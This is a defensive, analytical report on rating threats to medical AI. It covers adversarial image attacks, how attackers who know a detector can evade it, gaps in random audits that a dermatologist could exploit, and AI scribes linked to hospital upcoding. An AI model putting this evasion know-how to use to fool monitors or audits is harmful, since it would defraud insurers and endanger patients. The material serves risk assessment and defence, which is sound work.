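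A short AI course does not seem to be enough to protect doctors from faulty AI advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned some to receive advice containing deliberate errors, and this group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

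### Automatic detectors

Software might catch attacks that people miss. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma et al., 2019) found that simple detectors could tell adversarial medical images from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.98 (a perfect score is 1). But according to Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, the team used four standard attacks, which are designed to fool the classifier but not to evade a detector.

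A detector learns to recognise the traces that known attacks leave behind. An attacker who does not know about the detector will leave those traces, but one who does can look for an alteration that fools both the detector and the medical model. A detector tested only against unaware attackers may therefore give much less protection than its score suggests.

*RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, found that detectors that did well on unaltered images were not necessarily better at resisting alterations designed to fool them. Attackers with full knowledge of a detector could generally defeat it, but they did not always need that knowledge. Among detectors built on CLIP, a widely used image model, alterations designed to fool one detector also fooled another at least 77.6% of the time.

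Some detectors do better against attackers who adapt. *AdvQDet* (2024) describes one that looks for people who send a model a series of similar images to work out what fools it. In tests on general images, with attackers who adjusted their queries to avoid detection, it caught all six kinds of attack tried, after an average of no more than three queries. In other tests, the attacker knew part or all of the detector's design. But a detector of this kind would probably miss someone who perfects an image on a substitute model and submits it once, or a dermatologist who learns slowly from the claims of many different patients.

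An assessor should ask a vendor for results against attacks the detector was trained on, attacks it wasn't trained on, and attackers who know how it works. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps these tests separate. For CT scans, *CTForensics* (2026) provides 75,990 images for testing whether a detector can recognise the output of ten generators, but a fixed collection of images cannot show how well the detector would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. The vendor should also have tested the detector on medical images, since, according to *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), standard methods have had limited success on them, despite Ma and colleagues' early results.

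Detectors can also fail when used at a new hospital. Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, built a detector for synthetic chest X-rays and set its threshold to flag about 5% of genuine ones. It caught 4,677 of 5,000 fakes from a generator it had never seen and wrongly flagged 110 of 2,297 genuine X-rays from the collection used to set the threshold. On genuine X-rays from a different collection, it wrongly flagged 568 of 957 (59.4%). Ordinary image compression also reduced its AUC from 0.987 to 0.841. The person submitting the fakes had no access to the detector, so the catch rate is weak evidence of how well it would work against attackers who do.

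Shahriyar and colleagues also point out that a detector of synthetic images cannot confirm that an examination took place. Even a perfect detector would pass a genuine X-ray of the wrong patient.

### How likely is an audit to catch someone?

An institution that cannot check every case closely can audit a sample. Suppose it audits a share *a* of cases, and an auditor who looks at a manipulated case recognises it with probability *d*. The chance that any one manipulated case comes to light is then *a* × *d*, so the chance that it escapes is 1 − *ad*. The chance that *n* manipulated cases all escape is (1 − *ad*)^*n*, which gives:

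Chance of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − *ad*)^*n*

If an insurer audits 5% of claims and its auditors recognise 40% of the manipulated photographs they see, each manipulated claim has a 2% chance of being caught. The chance of catching at least one is about 64% after 50 manipulated claims and 87% after 100. Only manipulated claims raise this chance, and a dermatologist who alters one photograph a week would take almost a year to submit 50.

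| Share audited (*a*) | Chance of recognising a manipulated case (*d*) | At least one catch in 50 cases | At least one catch in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 87% |
| 5% | 80% | 87% | 98% |
| 5% | 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 40% | 18% | 33% |

The reader studies suggest that *d* could be very low for some attacks. In the study by Mirsky and colleagues, radiologists recognised only about 7% of the places where a tumour had been removed from a scan, even after a warning.

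The formula holds only if cases are independent, meaning that an auditor who misses one manipulated photograph is no more likely to miss the next. This is doubtful, because an auditor who cannot recognise a trick will probably keep missing it. Suppose 40% of auditors always recognise the trick, the other 60% never do, and the same auditor handles all of one dermatologist's claims. The average *d* is still 40%, but the chance of a catch is only about 37% after 50 manipulated claims and can never exceed 40%. Rotating auditors would improve the chance of a catch.

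The formula also leaves out false alarms. Wang and colleagues' readers wrongly suspected 7.6% of genuine images. If auditors do the same and the insurer audits 5% of claims, an honest doctor who submits 100 claims has about a 32% chance of being falsely accused at least once. One suspicious image is a reason to investigate further but weak evidence of fraud.

Finally, the formula assumes that the institution chooses cases at random. If an insurer audits only claims above a certain amount, a dermatologist who knows the rule can avoid audits by manipulating only smaller claims. For those claims *a* is zero, so the chance of detection is zero however many there are. The same problem arises where dermatologists review only the lesions that DERM labels suspicious, because nobody checks a false benign label. Even with random audits, an attacker can reduce *d* by choosing borderline cases. An insurer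 can still tell doctors that it audits their claims, as long as they cannot predict which ones.

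## How often does it happen, and is it worth preparing for?

Public records contain very few confirmed attacks on AI models of any kind. Tuovinen and Halunen searched six incident databases in November 2023 for their paper *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* They counted a case only if a reliable report described a real event in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in the AI itself and caused actual harm. Six cases qualified, and none of them took place in clinical care.

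The costliest of the six was a fraud in China, where criminals got past the facial recognition protecting a local government's tax system and made $77 million from fake invoices. In another case, Facebook users slightly altered posts containing COVID-19 disinformation to get them past the company's filters. At least one of the six is a doubtful fit because it was an ordinary software attack, in which malicious code was hidden in a component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. Another 27 cases partly qualified, but most were demonstrations by people who meant no harm.

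*When Your AI Becomes a Target* combined earlier reports with newly collected ones and still found only 32 incidents. Many happened because an organisation had not followed ordinary good security practice.

These searches do not prove that nobody has attacked a clinical model. Tuovinen and Halunen expect that they missed some incidents, and their search is now three years old. Their conditions also exclude some of the cases that matter most in medicine. The Practice Fusion deal would not count because nobody exploited a weakness in an AI, and OpenEvidence's allegations against its rivals would not count because no court confirmed them.

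### Theft and ransomware

Ordinary attacks on health care organisations are common. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers October 2024 to November 2025, counts 1,438 confirmed breaches in health care. Outsiders were behind 81% and insiders behind 19%. The motive was financial in 99% and espionage in 2%. Intruders most often got in through software flaws (20%), phishing messages (14%) or stolen passwords (11%), and many then installed ransomware.

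The 19% figure for insiders includes people who made mistakes, because Verizon's definition of a threat actor covers even an employee who leaves sensitive papers in the seat pocket of a plane. Staff mistakes are a persistent cause of breaches in health care, so the share of malicious insiders must be lower.

This is not evidence that outsiders are also the main threat to a model's answers, because Verizon counts a breach only when data reach someone who has no right to them. If a dermatologist sends an insurer a doctored photograph from their own account, no data reach an unauthorized person, so the case would not appear among the 1,438 even if the insurer caught it.

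Across all industries, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws that the US government lists as already in use by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. A hospital with unpatched servers should probably patch them before it prepares for attacks that add invisible noise to X-rays. Patching would also protect its AI, since an intruder on the network may be able to reach the model or its data.

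### Did AI add billions to hospital bills?

The closest thing to large-scale, incentive-driven manipulation is in billing, where hospitals now use two kinds of AI tool. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Coding software searches notes and test results for diagnoses the hospital could bill. American insurers usually pay for a hospital admission according to its category, and a secondary diagnosis such as anaemia can move it into a category that pays more.

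In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) used claims from April 2022 to March 2025 to look for signs that hospitals were coding patients as sicker without treating them more. They work for Blue Health Intelligence, which analyses data for the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, so their employer's clients pay the hospitals' bills. In the tenth of hospitals where coding changed most, the share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8%. In the other hospitals it rose from 51.2% to 55.4%.

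The clearest example came from childbirth. Heavy bleeding after delivery can cause anaemia, which doctors often treat with a blood transfusion. The team compared how often hospitals billed for this anaemia with how often they gave transfusions.

| Maternity admissions | Anaemia coded, spring 2022 | Anaemia coded, early 2025 | Transfusion given, spring 2022 | Transfusion given, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
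| Hospitals where the diagnosis grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The team chose the hospitals in the first row because their use of the diagnosis had grown, so that row was bound to show a rise. Those hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, which suggests they had been missing some real cases, but catching up cannot explain why they ended well above the others. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system where complex coding had grown unusually fast, and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the anaemia. This audit is the strongest evidence in the paper, though the insurer had an interest in the result and the hospital system was an extreme case.

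The evidence that AI caused the increase is much weaker. Wennberg and colleagues rely on timing, hospital surveys and vendor press releases. They also cite research that found hospitals coding increasingly severe diagnoses between 2012 and 2019, when people did most of the coding by hand.

Press coverage focused on a larger number, which does not appear in their paper. In a press release on AI in hospital billing, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, the insurers' federation, said that about $2.3 billion in spending "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding, roughly $663 million for inpatients and at least $1.67 billion for outpatients. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), a news article from an association for health care finance staff, reported that AI coding "drove" this spending over three years. The press release is more cautious about the cause and does not give a period.

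*Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, an article from the federation, partly explains the $2.3 billion figure. Researchers looked across the country for hospitals whose coding followed the same patterns as that of known AI adopters. If they identified likely AI users by a jump in coding, the figure cannot show that AI caused the jump. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, notes that the research does not identify which AI tools the hospitals used, if any. The paper itself attributes only about $22 million to the anaemia diagnosis.

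### The study of 1.2 million visits

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) had better information about who used AI. It covered 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 doctors at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF), 698 of whom had adopted an AI scribe. It measured billing in relative value units, which Medicare uses to price doctors' work, and compared the change in each adopter's billing after adoption with the change in other doctors' billing over the same weeks.

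Doctors with a scribe billed 1.81 more units a week than expected from the comparison. UCSF reports this as a 5.8% increase, and it is worth about $3,044 a year per doctor at Medicare's rates. Insurers did not deny a larger share of these doctors' claims.

Much of the increase may reflect more work. Adopters saw 0.80 more patients a week, while their billing per visit rose by only 0.04 units. For a doctor with 20 visits a week, the rise per visit adds 0.8 units, less than half of the total increase. Advisory Board (2026) reports that a later study at several sites found a smaller effect of 0.49 more visits a week and about $167 more revenue a month for each clinician.

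The UCSF researchers studied tools that their own health system had introduced, and doctors chose whether to use them. Doctors who were keen to adopt a scribe may have differed from the rest in ways the comparison could not account for. Holmgren and colleagues say further research must establish whether the extra units came from more services, more accurate coding or upcoding.

The steady denial rate does not settle this either, because the claims may have been accurate or insurers may have been unable to tell that they weren't. The study also ended in April 2025, before some insurers changed their approach. In October 2025, for example, Cigna began automatically lowering many claims for complex visits by one level unless the records clearly supported the higher one (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025, *Policy brief*).

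### The hospitals' reply

Hospitals say their records are now more complete and their patients are sicker. The American Hospital Association, which represents the organisations that receive the money, points in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) to an ageing population, more chronic disease and the movement of simpler treatment out of hospitals. It also cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick a hospital's patients are. But analysts calculate that index from the categories hospitals bill, so more aggressive coding would raise it even if patients' health had not changed. Ageing also does little to explain a threefold rise in anaemia among new mothers in three years.

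Shawn Stack of HFMA, whose members include the people who manage hospitals' billing, raised a more specific objection. He told HFMA's news service that doctors treat many cases of anaemia after childbirth with iron or observation, so the lack of a transfusion does not make the diagnosis false. This is a good reason to distrust the comparison with transfusions, but it does not rebut the audit, which checked clinical criteria.

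The hospitals also accuse insurers of upcoding. Under Medicare Advantage, Medicare pays private insurers more for members with more serious diagnoses. The American Hospital Association cites a 2025 estimate by MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. The association adds that in March 2026 one insurer settled a federal lawsuit over upcoding allegations, and that Massachusetts sued another in May.

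Insurers' upcoding suggests that they respond to the same incentive as hospitals when their own income depends on diagnoses, though it would not make a hospital's claim any more accurate.

### Better records or gaming?

A claim lists diagnoses but does not show how the doctor arrived at them. Suppose a hospital starts billing for anaemia in twice as many mothers. Doctors may previously have left real cases out of their notes, or the software may now flag slightly low blood counts that nobody used to consider worth a diagnosis. Or the software may be adding diagnoses that patients do not have. The claim would show the same code in all three cases.

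Dai and colleagues, academics at Johns Hopkins and Harvard, write that higher billing does "not necessarily mean upcoding", because busy doctors often omit long-standing conditions. They mention a Texas cancer practice where the average number of diagnoses recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 with AI scribes. That average alone cannot show whether the extra diagnoses were real, but an auditor could check them against test results and recordings of the visits.

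Even a careful audit would have trouble establishing intent. HFMA describes a study in which Trilliant Health, a company that advises hospitals, insurers and drug makers, examined billing at six large health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. Billing shifted towards higher-paid visit codes at all six, to differing degrees. Trilliant considered fraud unlikely because it would have required a conspiracy between AI companies or among doctors at unrelated institutions.

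That is a reasonable argument against deliberate fraud, but gaming does not require a conspiracy. Axios' *AI's unintended consequences* (2026) reports that vendors first sold scribes as a way to save doctors time, and now also sell them explicitly on their potential to increase revenue. If six hospitals each buy a product designed to find billable diagnoses, their coding will shift in the same direction even if no doctor intends to mislead anyone.

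Representatives of insurers and hospitals agreed at a workshop held by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a research organisation, that coding had become more intensive, especially in 2025. The institute's director told Axios that good data for that year did not yet exist. In a survey by the consultancy PwC, nearly 70% of actuaries at 27 health plans placed AI documentation and coding tools among their top three causes of rising costs, according to Digital Health Insights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026). The actuaries work for insurers, and PwC attributes more of the increase to labour, supplies and greater use of care than to these tools.

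Whoever is right, an insurer that plans to use a model to read claims or clinical notes should expect that another company's software designed with payment in mind has already shaped many of them, even if every diagnosis is correct.

### The case for spending the effort elsewhere

Finlayson did much to draw attention to attacks on medical AI but does not rank them high among its problems. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, he answers "Nowhere close!" to the question of whether they are the biggest concern. He thinks first of dataset shift, models that learn accidental patterns instead of real signs of disease, discriminatory bias, overdiagnosis and job losses. All of these can occur without an attacker, and some can affect every patient the system sees.

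A known weakness does not necessarily lead to attacks. Finlayson pointed out in 2019 that ways to hack pacemakers had existed for more than a decade, yet few people seemed motivated to use them. The comparison works well for sabotage, where most people have nothing to gain, but less well for billing, where a successful manipulation brings in money at once.

People with a motive usually have an easier method than invisibly altering an image, such as sending the insurer a photograph of another patient's melanoma. Finlayson accepts that invisible alterations would appeal only to someone willing to alter a real picture but not to send a false one. He thinks legal and moral scruples would put many doctors in that position. He also conceded in 2019 that attacks on image classifiers were not yet very realistic, because he could find no insurer or regulator that used such classifiers for approvals.

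Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected more broadly to research on invisible changes. They looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need to make a change indistinguishable from the original, and could not find a convincing one. Their best-known example is the stop sign. Researchers had shown that carefully designed stickers could make a self-driving car misread one, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no expertise and works in any light.

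Their argument also weakens the usual version of the mole case. A change needs to be invisible only if someone can compare the picture with the original, which the insurer never sees. The dermatologist therefore only needs a picture that looks like an ordinary photograph of a mole.

Evidence from industry supports this. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, including people from Meta and Norton, compared academic research with what security companies see in practice. Researchers design invisible noise using gradients, which show how a model's output would change with each small change to its input. The paper argued that real attackers mostly guess or use simple tricks because these take less effort.

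In 2023 conference slides with the same title, Apruzzese and colleagues describe looking for exceptions. They found no incident involving gradients in the AI Incident Database. They also obtained about 9,000 phishing pages that had left a security company's detector uncertain in July 2022. Most were unlike anything the detector had learned from. In a small sample of the rest, the team found tricks known for decades. In a contest to get past a phishing detector, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their own knowledge of phishing.

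*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for software that detects network intruders, but it cites Apruzzese's team rather than a new search. Verizon's latest data suggest that attackers still rely on familiar techniques even when they use generative AI. Fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware observations involved techniques with at most one known earlier example.

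Forecasts have also exaggerated the threat. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the research company Gartner predicted in 2020 that 30% of cyberattacks in 2022 would use data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. That prediction is very hard to reconcile with the handful of incidents in the public record.

Finally, protecting a system against attack can make it less accurate in ordinary use. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign detector that resists invisible changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs. A hospital faces the same choice with a mole classifier. If hardening the classifier causes it to miss a few more melanomas each year, those patients are harmed even if no one ever attacks it.

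### Do simple methods count?

The sceptics' evidence is much more about how people attack than whether they do. Gilmer and colleagues themselves define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker intends to cause a mistake, however the attacker produced it. Their examples include spam and pirated boxing broadcasts cropped or re-filmed to get past copyright detectors. Finlayson uses their definition to argue that trying different billing codes until one pays is already an attack on an insurer's model, though "a fairly boring one from a technical point of view". Choosing the most favourable of several genuine scans would count too.

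Manipulation in health care is fairly common by this definition. Finlayson reports that American hospitals spend up to $99,000 per physician a year on billing, and that in 2019 some providers were already investing in software to optimise their claims.

A drawback of the wider definition is that it groups a doctor who picks the better-paid of two accurate codes with someone who falsifies a cancer scan. The frequency of the first cannot justify expensive defences against the second. An assessor should therefore estimate the likely frequency of each method separately. The sceptics' findings are a good reason to start with the cheap methods.

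The evidence from phishing is also an imperfect guide to medicine. Phishers are outsiders who can try again under another name, whereas a doctor who is caught could lose their licence. Crude forgery is therefore riskier for a doctor, who has more reason to prefer a change that could pass as an honest choice.

### What does the lack of reports mean?

Attacks may be missing from the record because nobody recognised them. Apruzzese and colleagues admit they cannot yet prove that real attackers never compute gradients. Radiologists miss most tumours removed from scans, even after a warning, so a hospital could easily mistake an attack for an ordinary error. Abtahi and colleagues imagine a poisoned lung-cancer detector whose errors look like familiar inequalities in health care, and nobody finds the cause until researchers review old cases years later.

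The formula for audits can also show how strongly a lack of confirmed public reports counts as evidence against attacks having happened. If *r* is the chance that any one attack becomes a confirmed public report, *n* independent attacks all go unreported with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. With *r* at 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, 100 attacks would all go unreported about 37% of the time, but 500 would do so less than 1% of the time. The lack of reports would then be good evidence against thousands of attacks but weak evidence against a few dozen. If *r* is much lower, it is weak evidence against either.

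Nobody knows *r*, and it probably varies by type of attack. Sabotage that killed several patients would prompt an investigation, but choosing a slightly more favourable photograph would not. The lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against dramatic attacks than against small, profitable ones. It is not evidence that attacks are well hidden, though, because that reasoning could justify any fear.

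### Acting early or late

Finlayson and colleagues worried in *Science* that medicine could act too early, on a mistaken idea of the threat, or too late, when vulnerable systems had become hard to replace. Events since 2019 partly support both worries.

The best-known demonstrations at the time involved invisible changes to medical images. If regulators had then required every image classifier to resist such changes, developers would have spent money, and perhaps lost accuracy, defending against an attack that no one has yet documented in practice. The rule would also not have covered notes and billing codes, where the clearest disputes have since arisen.

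Acting late has been costly too. Hospitals adopted AI scribes before they and the insurers had agreed on how to tell a more complete record from an inflated one. Insurers have responded by lowering payments. TechTarget's *AI arms race leading to prior auth problems, reimbursement cuts* reports the Peterson institute's warning that broad cuts could hurt providers that never adopted the tools. Dai and colleagues expect small practices and clinics for poorer patients to be among the slowest to adopt AI scribes. These providers could miss the extra revenue and then be paid the lower rates.

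Some early measures avoid much of the dilemma because they don't depend on guessing the attacker's method. Dai and colleagues suggest random audits that compare the audio of a consultation with the signed note. This would expose an invented diagnosis whether it came from the doctor, the vendor or a software fault. The audits require recordings, so the hospital has to decide whether to keep them before it starts using the scribe.

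## How are the findings turned into a decision?

After describing the setting, listing motives, and judging capability and detection, an assessor still has to decide whether the risk is significant. Engineers have developed several methods to help find or rate threats, but most leave out motive, so the assessor has to add it.

### Finding the threats

The most detailed guide for medical devices is the *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021). MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC) wrote it with FDA funding after running training camps for manufacturers.

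The playbook cautions against telling engineers to think like an attacker, because skilled attackers have experience and time that engineers lack. It relies more on structured methods such as STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In the mole case, a dermatologist would be spoofing by submitting another patient's photograph under this patient's name, and tampering by altering the right photograph.

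Repudiation means disputing what someone did, and newcomers often find it the hardest of the six STRIDE categories to spot. MITRE and MDIC suggest looking for any point where cheating would have financial or legal consequences, and they note that the deceiver may be a legitimate user. Repudiation is the category that best fits a dermatologist who has a contract and authorized access to the system.

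STRIDE covers software in general, so an assessor also needs a list of attacks on AI. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for rating AI risks, lists MITRE ATLAS among the available building blocks. ATLAS is a public catalogue of methods that attackers and researchers have used against AI systems, including data poisoning and model theft. It is useful to a hospital team that has never heard of these attacks, but a method in the catalogue may still be unlikely at that hospital. A catalogue of technical attacks is also a poor guide to simple tricks, such as sending the most alarming of five genuine photographs.

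### Why rate ease instead of probability?

Safety engineers can count how often a pump breaks, but they can't count attacks that nobody has tried yet. FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) says neither historical data nor modelling can give the likelihood of a security incident, so it tells manufacturers to assess exploitability instead. MITRE and MDIC also advise against assigning probabilities to an attacker's steps, because they know of no effective way to calculate them.

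People also change their behaviour when circumstances change. A billing trick can go from rare to routine once more people hear about it, whereas a pump does not break more often because someone has found a way to profit from the failure.

The FDA expects weaknesses to become easier to exploit as a device ages. It says that before launch, a manufacturer should either assume the worst case or justify a lower rating for the device's whole life. Assuming the worst case is safe for a single weakness, but if an assessor does it for every weakness, they all get the top rating and the manufacturer can't use the ratings to decide which to fix first.

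Ease is not the same as likelihood, though, since nobody has a reason to fool a classifier used only for teaching.

### Scores for software flaws and for attackers' effort

CVSS, the usual scoring system for software flaws, rates each flaw from 0 to 10. The assessor answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker can work over a network, whether they need an account, and how far the flaw exposes or corrupts data. The organisation that maintains CVSS stresses that the score measures severity, not risk.

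Coley and Chase (2019), in *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices*, adapted CVSS because it was designed for office computers and does not prompt assessors to think about patients. Their rubric breaks each CVSS question into simpler ones, uses the worst value when the answer is unknown, and flags answers that suggest a patient could be hurt. They recommend scoring in a group whose members together understand security, the device's engineering, harm to patients, clinical work and hospital IT. But they tell assessors to score each flaw in isolation, a practice that Elnawawy and colleagues criticised.

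CVSS is a poor fit for AI even with these changes. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) describes an attempt to score a weakness in machine-learning algorithms. The result was the maximum score of 10.0, and the paper suggests that CVSS is probably at fault. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) notes that CVSS does not capture well those attacks on AI that make decisions worse without directly affecting data security or system availability. A misleading choice of photograph is one such attack, since every file is intact and every login is valid.

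Attack-potential scales measure the attacker's effort instead. The best known is part of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security. Evaluators assign points for the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product that an attack requires, and for how hard it is to get access. A higher total means a harder attack.

This kind of scale suits medical AI because the total depends on who is attacking. A hospital technician who already handles scans scores few points for access, while an outsider might need months to get it.

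### Adding motive

None of these scores includes a reason to attack, although the NIST guide comes close with scales for an adversary's capability, intent and targeting. Even research on medical AI tends to describe attackers in technical terms. For example, *Safeguarding biomedical AI* (Ay, Topaloglu and Zhang, 2026) matches attackers' capabilities to goals such as reconstructing training data, but its table does not cover why anyone would want the data.

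Leaving out motive can greatly change a risk rating. Mercolli and colleagues score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for occurrence, severity and lack of detectability, then multiply the three scores. In their example, an AI model that is not robust scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, the highest result in the table. They chose 3 for occurrence partly because they did not expect malicious attacks. If the same model were used to decide payments, and manipulation caused errors in more than 5% of cases, occurrence would score 10 on their scale and the total would rise to 800.

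### A worked rating of the mole classifier

The insurer's mole classifier can serve as an example. As before, the dermatologist who supplies the photograph also bills for the removal. The ratings and sums of money are invented.

The assessor rates each threat from 1 to 3 on four scales:

- **Motive:** 1 means no known reason to attack, 2 means some reason, and 3 means regular income or a strong conviction.
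- **Ease:** 1 means the person lacks the necessary access, 2 means the attack takes special skill or weeks of work, and 3 means anyone in that role could do it today.
- **Escape:** 1 means routine checks would probably catch it, 2 means an audit might, and 3 means that even an auditor would probably miss it.
- **Harm:** 1 means a small loss of money, 2 means an unnecessary minor procedure or a short delay, and 3 means serious injury or death.

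An attacker needs both a workable method and a good chance of escaping notice, so the assessor uses the lower of the ease and escape scores as the opportunity score. The risk is significant if motive, opportunity and harm all score at least 2. If motive scores 1 but harm scores 3, the assessor puts the threat on a watch list and checks it again whenever the setting changes.

| Actor and method | Motive | Ease | Escape | Harm | Result |
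|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist sends the most alarming of several genuine photographs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Significant |
| Dermatologist sends a photograph of another patient's melanoma | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Significant |
| Dermatologist adds invisible noise to the right photograph | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Significant |
| Manager at the insurer makes the classifier stricter to reduce payments | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Significant |
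| Patient tries to get a harmless mole removed at the insurer's expense | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Not significant |
| Engineer at the software vendor plants a hidden flaw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Watch list |
| Outside intruder changes labels | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Watch list |

The two simplest tricks, using an alarming photograph and using the wrong patient's photograph, need no technical skill. Making the classifier robust to invisible noise would address only the attack in the third row.

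An insurer is most likely to leave out the manager's row, because it concerns the insurer's own staff. This threat also has the worst harm of the four significant ones, since a patient with a real melanoma might put off having it removed after the insurer refuses to pay.

The ratings apply only to this setting. If patients took the photographs on their own phones, the patient's score for ease would rise from 1 to 3, and the threat from patients would become significant too.

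### Does cheating pay?

Where the motive is money, the assessor can check it with a calculation. Suppose a dermatologist manipulates *n* cases and gains *g* dollars from each. The penalty is *F* dollars, and *P* is the chance of being caught at least once. On average, cheating pays when:

*n* × *g* > *P* × *F*

The audit formula gives *P*. If the dermatologist gains $200 from each of 100 cases, the total gain is $20,000. The table shows the expected penalty if being caught costs $50,000.

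| Share of claims audited | Chance that an auditor recognises a manipulated case | Chance of at least one catch | Expected penalty | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 87% | about $43,000 | No |
| 5% | 10% | 39% | about $19,700 | Just |
| 1.3% | 40% | 41% | about $20,300 | Just not |
| 0.5% | 40% | 18% | about $9,000 | Yes |

An insurer that audits 5% of claims therefore seems to have a wide margin, but the margin depends on its auditors. It disappears if they recognise only one manipulated photograph in ten, or if a single auditor who either always or never recognises the manipulation handles all of the dermatologist's claims. In the second case, the chance of catching the dermatologist stays just under 40% and the expected penalty stays at about $19,900.

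The calculation assumes that the dermatologist completes all 100 cases and keeps the money. In practice, the first catch would probably end the scheme. The assessor can allow for this by looking at one case at a time. If the insurer audits 5% of claims and has a 40% chance of recognizing manipulation in an audited claim, each manipulated case brings in $200 and carries an expected penalty of 0.05 × 0.40 × $50,000 = $1,000. If the insurer audits only 0.5%, the expected penalty falls to $100, which is less than the $200 gain, so cheating is profitable. The gain and the expected penalty are equal when the insurer audits 1% of claims. Calculating per case is also easier, because the assessor doesn't need to guess how many cases someone would manipulate.

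Both versions assume that the insurer can prove its case and impose the penalty. This is reasonable when the photograph shows another patient's mole, but much less so when the dermatologist has picked the most alarming of several genuine photographs, because an auditor would have great trouble showing that the choice was dishonest. If the worst outcome is repaying the $200, the dermatologist has nothing to lose by trying, however many claims the insurer audits. Audits can therefore deter dermatologists from submitting another patient's photograph, but do little to stop them from choosing the most alarming genuine one.

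### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation compares only the dermatologist's gain and loss, so it leaves out harm to patients. A hundred manipulated cases could mean a hundred unnecessary removals, each leaving a scar and perhaps a false record of cancer. An insurer that considered only its own $20,000 would probably audit too little. Some dermatologists will also misjudge the odds and cheat even when it doesn't pay, and a later penalty does not undo the surgery.

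Weighing an attacker's financial gain against the risk works badly for people who mean well. A doctor who is sure that a mole is dangerous may manipulate the photograph to get treatment approved, whether or not the fee is worth the risk. The assessor should therefore rate this motive by how often the system refuses such treatment.

Finally, some attackers, such as criminals abroad, may face almost no penalty even if the insurer discovers the attack. For them, an attack is worthwhile if it brings in more than it costs. More audits would limit the damage but would not deter them, so the assessor has to rely on the ratings for ease and harm, as FDA guidance does for attackers in general.

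Deterrence also depends on how likely people think they are to be caught. An audit may catch dermatologists who cheat, but it will not discourage them if they do not know about it.

### How reliable are the scores?

Many hospital risk assessments multiply scores, as Mercolli and colleagues do. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that this is invalid because the scores are ranks, like places in a race. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning.

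For the mole classifier, multiplying the four scores gives 54 both for the most alarming genuine photograph (3 × 3 × 3 × 2) and for the manager who makes the classifier stricter (2 × 3 × 3 × 3), even though the first threat leads to an unnecessary scar and the second could leave a melanoma untreated.

Small changes in a rating can also affect scores unevenly. In an example from Shebl and colleagues, two failures both score 192, one with a severity of 3 and the other with a severity of 8. Raising each severity by one point increases the first score to 256 but the second only to 216, so the less severe failure now appears more urgent.

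Taking the lower of two scores avoids some of this problem because it depends only on their order. The method still works only if a 2 for ease means about the same as a 2 for escape, which is a matter of judgement.

Even a good scoring method cannot account for a threat that nobody listed. Shebl and colleagues studied two teams at English hospitals that assessed the use of two antibiotics. Neither team listed missed doses as a possible failure, yet missed doses made up seven of the 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' records. An assessor should therefore check the list against past fraud cases, complaints and audit results, as well as asking colleagues what could go wrong.

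#### Do assessors agree with each other?

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users, most of whom had used it for at least four years. Each scored four security flaws. For all five flaws tested, users split about 60 to 40 on whether the flaw affected anything beyond the vulnerable component. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings. Some of these changes may have been small, since a slight difference in score can move a flaw from "medium" to "high".

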